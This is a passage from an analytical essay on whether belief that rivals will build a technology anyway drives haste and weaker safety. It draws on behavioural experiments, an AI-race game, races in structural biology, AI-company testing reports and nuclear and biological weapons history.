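A control group read only about the products. A second group also read relevant facts, such as that both journeys would definitely take place and that other people were facing the same choice. The remaining two groups each read these facts plus a different excuse: that the flight would take place anyway and someone else might take the seat, or that the flight would take place anyway and the seat might stay empty.

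Both versions present the harm as inevitable, but only the one about another passenger is the replacement argument. The one about the empty seat appeals to waste and involves no rival.

Both excuses led more people to choose the products with higher emissions, and the waste excuse had the larger effect. A later version of the study is the first chapter of Holzmann's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*. In that version, the waste excuse has a significantly larger effect than the facts alone, but the replacement excuse does not. So telling people that someone else might take the seat may have worked mainly by reminding them that there were other passengers.

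The excuses were also irrelevant to the real stakes. If the researchers carried out someone's choice of the train, the charity got its money whatever other passengers did. Everyone was therefore fully pivotal for the donation, and people who strictly followed the rule about moral costs should have ignored the excuses. The effect of the waste excuse suggests that some people respond to a plausible story without working out whether it applies to their decision. They may also have been thinking about a real flight rather than the donation.

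People who had read either excuse also thought that more of the others would choose the high-emission products and that doing so was more socially acceptable. They needed a smaller saving to switch to those products themselves, which Holzmann interprets as weaker moral reluctance to choose them.

Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that the excuse makes people feel less responsible, but no money depended on the answers about savings. Someone who thinks that refusing the flight achieves less would also switch for a smaller saving, even if they felt just as responsible. Holzmann acknowledges that the design cannot cleanly separate reluctance to act immorally from reluctance to break a social norm.

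Unlike the replaceable traders, people who read an excuse came to see the selfish choice as more acceptable. This may be because the researchers gave them a justification, while the traders in the market had to find their own. If so, public talk of inevitability might weaken norms in a way that competition alone does not.

One to two weeks later, participants made the same choices again without rereading the excuses. The waste excuse still affected two of the three choices. In the first survey, people had overestimated the share of others choosing the high-emission products by 11 to 23 percentage points. The researchers corrected this mistake for some of them, but the correction did not weaken the effect of the waste excuse.

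We would expect this if people chose the cheaper product for other reasons and used whatever justification was available. But the correction was only about how many others made the selfish choice. It gave people no reason to doubt the main claim of the waste excuse, that the plane would fly anyway.

In the second chapter of Holzmann's thesis, participants could buy up to two products that earned them money but caused emissions. Some participants were the only buyer in their market, while others shared it with a second buyer who could actually buy whatever they left.

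Total purchases were higher in the shared market, mainly because second buyers took what first buyers had left. First buyers could have used the expectation of this as an excuse to take more for themselves, but they did not buy much more. Participants thought it less appropriate to buy everything when there was another buyer, so a sense of fairness may have held first buyers back.

Sharing the market also reduced support for a carbon price by about five percentage points, but only when the revenue went into the general state budget. Holzmann suggests that people may have thought it unfair for a price to shut others out of the market. Being replaceable can affect which rules people want as well as what they do themselves.

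### From laboratory choices to AI companies

The sums in these experiments were small, usually 10 euros or less. The head of an AI company has far more to gain, but may also think the harm would be far greater. If someone considers a disaster 10,000 times as bad as the reward is good, the rule excuses them only if their chance of being pivotal is 1 in 10,000 or lower, which is hardly credible for the head of a leading company. Experiments with mice or donations cannot show whether people still weigh the odds this way when the stakes are so high.

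People have used this excuse for the gravest harms. Falk and colleagues cite the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's interviews with German doctors who had chosen which prisoners at Auschwitz would live or die. The doctors often justified taking part by saying that the killing would have gone on without them. But they said this afterwards, when they had strong reason to excuse themselves, so we can't tell from the interviews how much the belief influenced them at the time.

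The participants also decided alone, even when they belonged to a group. They couldn't discuss the choice, and they had no manager to obey or career to protect. In a company, many people contribute to a single system, so each can use colleagues as an excuse, as well as rival firms. Falk and colleagues recommend that organisations wanting moral conduct make individuals responsible for particular decisions. That might help inside an AI company, but colleagues who can talk to one another might also agree to refuse together, which the groups of eight couldn't do.

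People who took the money in these experiments could tell themselves that they made no difference, but not that they were making things better, because the harm was the same whoever caused it. A mouse died in the same way whoever agreed to its death, and a cancelled vaccine donation did the same damage whoever made the trade. The results therefore provide little evidence about a developer who builds a system because it expects a rival to build a more dangerous one.

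The participants also chose only whether to do harm or how much, never how quickly to develop something. A developer who accepts the excuse and decides to build may still take time to test. To find out whether it would, researchers need experiments in which going faster helps a player win.

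## How people behave when they are racing

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game in which going faster helps a player win. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to act as a company competing with the other for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

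The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid a small amount, which was 1.4 units higher for an Unsafe choice than for a Safe one, whatever the rival did.

Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

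### What the players responded to

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly recorded two predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict how people played. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. At the higher maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe that often had about an even chance of losing everything.

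The researchers added the 10 per cent maximum later, and players who faced it chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time. This may show that people take more risks when risks are very low, but the groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent group were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the differences between the three levels were not statistically significant.

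The rules may explain why a high maximum risk deterred so few people. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that move carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. A player who makes it earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and sharing the prize.

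After finding no support for their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. For players who had just played Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player in this group who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 65 per cent of the time after an Unsafe move. For players who had just played Unsafe, the same calculation gives about 73 per cent.

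The size of this effect is uncertain. In the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, the coefficient was only 0.282 (p = 0.057), which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. That regression accounts for lasting differences between pairs, so some of the larger estimate may come from pairs in which both players took many risks throughout, rather than from players responding to each other's moves. The researchers also warn that neither estimate isolates the effect of a single move, because every choice depends on all the earlier ones.

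The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the regression that produced the 0.607, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only if both players had just played Safe. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice of the race (p = 0.113). In simpler regressions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

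Trailing players also had a good reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe for the rest of the race and collect the extra 1.4 units each time at no risk. In reality, a careless AI company that comes second may still do great harm.

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population in which people imitate successful players. When the maximum risk is low, always playing Unsafe does best. At 60 per cent, the best strategy is to start Unsafe and then copy the rival's previous move, and at 90 per cent it is to start Safe and then copy. Two players who copy each other will keep making the same move if they both start with it. First moves can therefore determine how a whole race is played, much as expectations do in an assurance game. The real players were less consistent than those in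 the model, which fitted them best when it included a lot of random behaviour.

The experiment provides some evidence that people take less care when they see a rival take less care, but it does not test the excuse that someone else will do it. An Unsafe choice put only the player's own earnings at risk, so players had no disaster to feel responsible for. The researchers also did not vary whether the technology would arrive, because every race ended with one company achieving supremacy or a tie.

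### Believing that a rival exists

Haste can lead scientists to publish poor work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) surveyed 309 structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Each imagined having some early results for a project. Some, chosen at random, read that they were fairly confident nobody else was working on anything very similar, with less than a 10 per cent chance of a rival. The others read that the chance was above 90 per cent.

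Scientists who imagined no rival said they would take 17 months to finish and submit the paper, compared with 11 months for those who imagined one. Hill and Stein also asked which of six checks the scientists would carry out first, such as repeating the key experiments or reviewing the code. Imagining a rival lowered the score for these checks by only 3.4 per cent, although the scores for repeating the main experiment and running further ones fell by between 5 and 10 per cent.

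The scientists therefore planned to cut the time by a third while skipping very few checks. They may have meant to work longer hours or do each check faster. They may also have been reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip a check. The effect on speed is much clearer than the effect on care.

Researchers in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, gave similar answers to the same questions. Among 8,237 researchers, belief in a rival shortened the planned time in every field and lowered the score for checks in nearly all of them. However, the projects were imaginary. Hill and Stein had also contacted almost 100,000 people, and those who worry about rivals may have been more willing to reply.

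Someone who is 90 per cent sure that another team is about to solve the structure of the same protein believes something very like "someone else will build it anyway". These scientists planned to hurry. If they cared only about the knowledge, the belief would give them a reason to take their time or work on something else, because the world would soon have the structure without them. The obvious explanation is that scientists get more credit for being first. In this case, the belief speeds people up because they want that credit, even if they feel no less responsible.

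### What scientists do when the race is real

Hill and Stein also studied what structural biologists had done in practice, using the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of molecular structures. This database is unusually suitable because it records when teams collected their data and submitted the result, and because each structure's fit to the experimental evidence can be measured objectively. Hill and Stein estimated how promising each project had looked at the outset by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the organism it came from.

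They then compared projects near the top of this scale (the 90th percentile) with projects near the bottom (the 10th). The more promising projects were about four percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams, on a base of about 6 per cent. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might simply be harder to work with. Allowing for molecular size reduced the difference in quality by only about 10 per cent, but other things can also make a protein difficult. Hill and Stein therefore used publicly funded structural genomics groups, which have less reason to race, as a comparison. These groups aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and only about 20 per cent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 per cent of other scientists' structures.

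Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because these groups did not show it to the same extent as other scientists. Their structures were somewhat worse for the more promising proteins, but the decline was much smaller, and they spent slightly longer on those proteins, while others spent less time. The difference implies that competition makes scientists finish promising projects more than four months sooner and lowers the quality of those projects by 0.4 standard deviations. For the least promising proteins, where there was little to race for, these groups and other scientists produced work of about the same quality.

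Hill and Stein's comparison is the best evidence in this section that competition makes people less careful in real work. It could still be misleading if difficulty affects the two groups differently. But the survey supports the same explanation, and the quality results held when Hill and Stein compared promising and less promising projects led by the same scientist. The difference therefore can't be due entirely to careless scientists choosing promising proteins.

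Later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality, usually by starting from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, based on roughly $120,000 for a typical structure. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Scientists can improve a poor protein structure later, but there may not be time to fix an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

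### Racing on an exaggerated fear

How much the scientists gain by hurrying depends on what happens to those who come second. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) identified 1,611 races in which teams had independently finished the same structure before either result became public. They compared what happened to the winners and the losers, then asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect in a similar situation.

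| | What the scientists expected | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten between submitting a paper and publishing it | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after being beaten | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

The scientists were too pessimistic on all three counts, and the errors compound. If we multiply the chance of being beaten by the loss of citations, the scientists expected to lose about 16 per cent of their citations on average, which is about 25 times the loss of about 0.6 per cent that the data imply. Someone who races to avoid losing citations might sensibly take more time if they knew how small the average loss was.

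This calculation makes slowing down look safer than it is. The 3 per cent covers only the last months of a project, when the paper is already with a journal, and a team can also be beaten earlier. It is also based on scientists who are mostly hurrying, so a team that took six more months might face a much higher risk. Losing can also do lasting damage. The losers' later work received 20 per cent fewer citations, and 34 per cent fewer if they were new to the field. But when Hill and Stein looked only at the races most like the one in their survey, the scientists were still too pessimistic.

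Mistaken beliefs made people behave better in the mouse experiment, but accurate beliefs would probably encourage restraint among scientists, because they overestimate how much they would lose by holding back. Hill and Stein suggest that better information might ease scientists' worries, but testing whether it changes their behaviour would mean giving some of them the figures on those losses and seeing whether they slow down.

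AI companies may make the same mistake. A developer can overestimate how close its rivals are, how likely they are to launch first, or how much it would lose if they did. In the assurance game, any of these errors could make building look better than holding back. But a company may lose much more by coming second in AI than a scientist does by coming second in solving a protein, whose paper still receives 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations. We can't tell from the protein data how customers or investors would treat a company that came second.

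### Playing out an AI race

Role-playing exercises are closer to the situation of AI developers but much less controlled. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the US and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the game's three lead facilitators learned from almost 200 hours of play, across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Someone from outside the team questioned the facilitators about the patterns they had noticed.

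In the games, the companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Cooperation was hard and usually happened only when a government stepped in, for example by nationalising the companies or partnering with them. Even players who had agreed to slow down and focus on safety struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Players often split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side then used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. The games with good outcomes almost always involved coordination.

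We can't easily tell how much of this behavior comes from the players and how much from the game's design. Its designers set it up to resemble a race, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The facilitators who ran the games also supplied the observations. Players may take more risks than real executives because nobody is harmed if they fail, or fewer because they came to learn about AI safety. To tell how much the expectation of a race contributed, we would need to compare these games with a version in which players expect their rivals to hold back.

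*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an earlier paper on the game, presents role play as a way to explore plausible futures, find critical decisions and educate people, which are more modest aims than prediction. The 43 games are useful for those purposes because they show ways an agreement can fail that a model with two choices leaves out, such as the election of a president with different views, or a company stealing a rival's system while negotiating with it.

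Over the years, Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more willing to accept the idea of China winning, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. In the assurance game, such an agreement raises L, the value of losing. With the payoffs used earlier, if L rose from 0 to 2, a developer should build only if it thought its rival was more than 67 per cent likely to build, up from 40 per cent. Governments might therefore reduce the pressure to race by making defeat less frightening, even if they cannot agree to stop.

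In these games, several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and interruptions to the supply of computer chips slowed progress without stopping it. Both results depend on how the designers think AI progresses, though they appear to support the inevitability belief. The facilitators conclude that there is "no predetermined path that AI technology is bound to follow".

### Testing time at AI companies

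In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter said that the staff and groups who assess OpenAI's models had recently been given only days to do so, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that a current tester called the change reckless. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also describes a fall from months to days. All three articles rely on the Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

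When the online publication Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for dealing with dangerous capabilities. A written policy describes what a company intends to check, but it doesn't show whether testers had enough time to do so.

If the report is right, OpenAI showed less restraint in testing than it had two years earlier, while competition was growing. That fits the claim that rivals make developers hurry, but there are less worrying explanations. Testers may have automated work they once did by hand, or a new model may have differed so little from the last one that they could reuse earlier results. The testers' complaints make it less likely that these explanations account for the whole change, but the number of days alone can't rule them out.

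Release dates are just as hard to interpret. Suppose two companies repeatedly launch new models within a week of each other. One may be rushing to answer the other, but both may have received the same new chips a few months earlier. A company might also have finished its tests long before and waited for a rival's launch because it thought that would be a good time to release. To show that a rival's launch caused haste, we would need to know when the company had planned to release its model and which tests it dropped after learning of the launch.

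Even those records would not separate the belief in inevitability from ordinary competition, because a rival's launch strengthens both. Cases in which only one of them changes would be the most useful. If a government laboratory built a dangerous capability it did not plan to sell, companies would have more reason to think the capability inevitable but would face no new competitor for customers. The belief would be a more likely cause if they then cut their testing, whereas competition would be a better explanation if they cut it only when a rival threatened their sales.

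## What past weapons and technology races show

Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. People at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first bombs, stopped believing they had a rival while they were still at work. This makes the project the clearest historical test of whether such a belief drives development. If the same fear kept the programme going, work should have slowed once the people in charge learned that Germany had no bomb.

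### The race against a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret. After fission was discovered, he asked colleagues in the United States and France not to publish results suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. A group in Paris published anyway in the spring of 1939, and German physicists soon alerted their government. That August, Szilard drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and Albert Einstein signed it.

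American fears peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote in June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence about German work and was guessing at Germany's progress from his own. The guess supported his request for a faster American programme.

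That same month, Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments chief and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) concludes that the Americans rushed to build a bomb when they did not need to, but accepts that the scientists were right to press for one in 1942, given how little they knew. The belief was therefore false but reasonable, and it was an important cause of the decision to build.

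By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the Germans were making no progress toward a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but would not treat the question as settled while any doubt remained. His caution was not unreasonable, given how terrible a German bomb would have been. But a developer who demands certainty before slowing down will almost never slow down, because it is very hard to prove that a secret programme does not exist.

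The Alsos mission was a team of scientists and soldiers who followed the invading armies through Europe. When Strasbourg fell in November 1944, they found papers showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in research on reactors. Years later, the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, called this evidence "irrefutable" (quoted in Quinn, 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*), but at the time he wanted further investigations to confirm it.

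Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He explains in *Rotblat Account* that he had joined to stop Hitler from being the only one with a bomb, so "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

His motives may have been more mixed. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British had their own reasons to remove him. They were in a dispute with Groves over foreign scientists, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. His wife was also trapped in Poland. Rotblat recalled being shocked in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, yet he stayed for another nine months. Shortly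 before he died, he told a writer for The New York Review of Books that the Alsos findings had convinced him to leave. That explanation fits the dates better, but as far as anyone knows, no other scientist at Los Alamos left for this reason.

Rotblat asked other scientists why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these troubled scientists were a minority, and that most of the others had no moral scruples about the work. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Richard Feynman said ruefully, near the end of his life, that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

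Not everyone had heard the news. Security officers forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving, and the historian Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, says that Groves tried to limit what the scientists knew so that they would keep working. But ignorance can't explain why they continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Byers notes that they also generally knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. She adds that work was less hurried in Chicago, where the main problems had been solved, and scientists there did discuss the bomb's consequences. In June 1945 a group that included Szilard urged the government not to use it on Japan without warning. This suggests that working in a hurry can keep people from reconsidering their reasons for hurrying.

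Before Germany's defeat, the Manhattan Project's leaders had found reasons to continue besides the race with Germany. In May 1943 a committee overseeing the project favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In March 1945 Groves and the undersecretary of war discussed whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves said that flinching would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. They agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead.

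Fear of a rival therefore explains why the Manhattan Project began much better than it explains why the project continued. By the time that fear had gone, the project had money, staff, momentum and a new target, and the Soviet Union was a possible future rival. Learning that a competitor is less of a threat than feared may slow an AI company much more before it commits than after it has spent billions.

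The American bomb programme also helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that if the Americans had not rushed to build theirs, the Soviets could not have stolen its secrets and followed so quickly. The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one, and the Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates that spies saved the Soviet programme about two years.

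### The hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949, shocked Washington. It came almost four years before American experts expected it, according to Houghton's doctoral dissertation on American scientific intelligence. Some officials and scientists responded by proposing a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

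The US government asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 all eight members present advised against it. Six wrote that the United States should never build the bomb, and hoped that the country's example would help to limit war. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to renounce it too. Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Laboratories, later gave the more practical reason that nobody should plan to produce something before knowing how to make it.

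The six also answered the argument that the Soviet Union might build the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its many fission bombs. They thought the United States could accept the Soviets building the bomb first, even without trusting them.

President Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes. According to people who were there, he asked whether the Russians could do it, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that in that case there was no choice. The belief that someone else would build the bomb apparently decided the matter for Truman and gave the physicist Edward Teller a better argument for something he already wanted. Teller had wanted to build the bomb since 1942, when the Soviet Union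 was an ally. The Federation of American Scientists says that he pressed for it first for personal intellectual reasons and only later for geopolitical ones.

The belief also led some objectors to join the work. Hans Bethe, another leading physicist, refused at first, then did important work on the bomb. He later recalled thinking that somebody else would do it if he didn't (the replacement argument), and that at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament (the better-hands argument).

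Truman's belief was correct. Soviet scientists had been studying fusion weapons since the 1940s, well before he decided. Whether his decision was necessary depends on how much the United States would have lost by waiting. In the table, a two-stage bomb uses radiation from a fission explosion to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel. This design allows enormous yields, which the table gives in millions of tons of TNT.

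| Date | Country | What it tested | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | First two-stage device, too bulky to use as a weapon | 10.4 |
| 16 November 1952 | United States | Large fission bomb | 0.5 |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | One-stage bomb with some fusion fuel | 0.4 |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Two-stage device suited to a usable weapon | 15 |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First two-stage bomb | 1.6 |

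Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, used these dates in *The Advisors* (1976) to argue that the committee had been right. He imagined that the United States had held back in 1950 and begun a crash programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953. York thought that even if the Soviets had kept to the same schedule, the Americans would have had a two-stage bomb at about the same time as them. Until then, the Americans would have had large fission bombs about thirty times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. York thought the Soviets would more likely have taken longer without the American test of 1952, which showed them that such a bomb was possible and may have given them clues to its design. Soviet designers later denied learning the design this way.

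York's estimate looks slightly optimistic. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the first two-stage test. If a programme begun in August 1953 had taken equally long, it would have succeeded in May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union. York expected smaller-scale research to continue in the meantime, which would have saved time. But Teller and Stanislaw Ulam devised the two-stage design in 1951, when many people were already working on the problem, and they might not have found it as quickly after a later start. A lag of six months, or even a year, would still have been a modest disadvantage for a country with a far larger stock of fission bombs.

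The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design his country's hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would not have reciprocated American restraint and would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness. This counts heavily against the hope that the American example would have stopped the Soviets. It weakens York's argument much less, because he allows for the possibility that the Soviets would have continued anyway.

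A fairer defence of Truman is that he didn't have York's table. In January 1950 nobody knew how well large fission bombs would work or how long the Soviets would need to build a hydrogen bomb, and American experts had just misjudged the timing of the Soviet atomic bomb by years. But Truman reportedly asked only whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. He also needed to ask how much it would matter if they built it first.

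### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can deliver a nuclear warhead in about half an hour. The Soviets tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, recalled secret 1958 forecasts that the Soviets would have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. That many missiles might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

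American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 their pictures had led to much lower estimates of the Soviet missile force. In a memoir quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Ellsberg says the new estimate was four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones. The declassified estimate from that month gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers. By either figure, the Americans were ahead, and earlier forecasts had been too high by hundreds of missiles.

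The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. If he hoped to frighten the Americans into caution, he got the opposite result, as one would expect from a rival that would rather build than fall behind.

Self-interest also shaped the forecasts. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, its rivals for money, gave much lower ones, which the government sidelined. But self-interest can't explain everyone's belief, because some people acted on that belief at their own expense. Ellsberg and a young colleague at RAND turned down its generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect.

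The build-up continued after the missile gap turned out to be imaginary. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles, about 26 times as many as in 1961, and the Air Force had asked for still more. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. It had planned for what the Soviets might build, which could always be more than they had built so far.

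The Soviet Union later built hundreds of missiles and overtook the American number around 1970. By then, the Soviets had watched the Americans build a thousand missiles and had backed down in the Cuban crisis of 1962. American fear of a Soviet lead had probably helped to bring one about, so the eventual lead doesn't show that the original forecast was roughly right but early. However, the Soviets might eventually have built a large force anyway.

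In both the missile gap and the Manhattan Project, fear of a rival's progress helped start the work, and the work continued after the fear proved false. This is discouraging for AI because it implies that correcting a mistake about a rival may not be enough to stop the work. But both cases come from a short period of war and near-war, and the historians and activists who retell them often choose them because the fears proved false. Other fears were correct, including American fears about Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb and British fears before 1939 that Germany was rearming.

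### What happened when people held back

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or keeping such weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

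So the prediction that others would go ahead was correct, and the United States held back anyway. It has done so for more than half a century, even after it learned what the Soviets had done. The sacrifice was real but small, and it was easier to make because Nixon's advisers thought that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones, and that the United States should not advertise a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

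The Soviet programme is a better example of the belief in inevitability. Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed this until he inspected American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. His superiors still wanted a report saying that there was one, and he resigned. We have only his word for much of this, but it closely resembles Rotblat's experience. Both men left after learning that there was no rival programme, while their institutions looked for a reason to continue. The secret programme also did harm at home, where anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people.

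In 1974, biologists paused some of their own research without any government order. Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they understood the dangers. As far as anyone knows, scientists in every country complied. The full pause lasted about seven months, until about 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for experiments expected to be more dangerous.

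The moratorium worked partly because the group was small, everyone expected the pause to end, and few experiments were profitable yet. The rules became harder to follow once researchers began racing to clone the gene for insulin. In 1977 a team at the University of California in San Francisco used genetic material that the American authorities had not yet approved for the purpose. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. Meanwhile the new company Genentech made its insulin genes from synthetic DNA, which the rules did not restrict in the same way, and announced human insulin in 1978. The moratorium is good evidence that scientists can stop together for a few months, but much weaker evidence that companies losing money by waiting would pause for several years.

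Restraint over human reproductive cloning has lasted longer. Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human beings. A few doctors said they would try it, and in December 2002 a company run by a religious sect claimed the birth of a cloned girl but offered no proof. Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned human being exists, even though the technology has advanced and Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in 2018.

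Nobody cloned a person in the two decades after 1997, even though the world had many laboratories and no binding treaty against it. But cloning offers few people anything they badly want, and it is dangerous. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Doctors who might lose their licences, or kill a baby, have strong reasons not to try. In 2018 a single researcher in China, He Jiankui, broke a similar norm against editing the genes of future children, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. When one person can break a norm cheaply, restraint succeeds only if almost everyone holds back. Building the most capable AI systems takes far more money and people, so fewer parties would have to agree, but each has much more to gain by refusing.

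### Are inventions inevitable?

The strongest general evidence for the inevitability belief is that people often discover the same thing independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made separately, including calculus, the telegraph and the theory of natural selection. They argued that a new invention depends mostly on what a culture already knows, so once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was bound to combine them. On this view the individual inventor matters little, as Hinton said of himself.

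The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He held that almost every scientific discovery would have had several discoverers, and that many appear to have only one because the others gave up when they heard the news. This is plausible, and protein scientists who lose races to publish are a modern example. But Merton's own cases give less support to the idea that the other discoverers would have followed soon. In the 264 multiple discoveries he studied with Elinor Barber, the discoverers were within a year of one another in about a fifth of cases, but ten or more years apart in about a third. If the choice is between having a dangerous technology now and having it in ten years, the second group is evidence for restraint.

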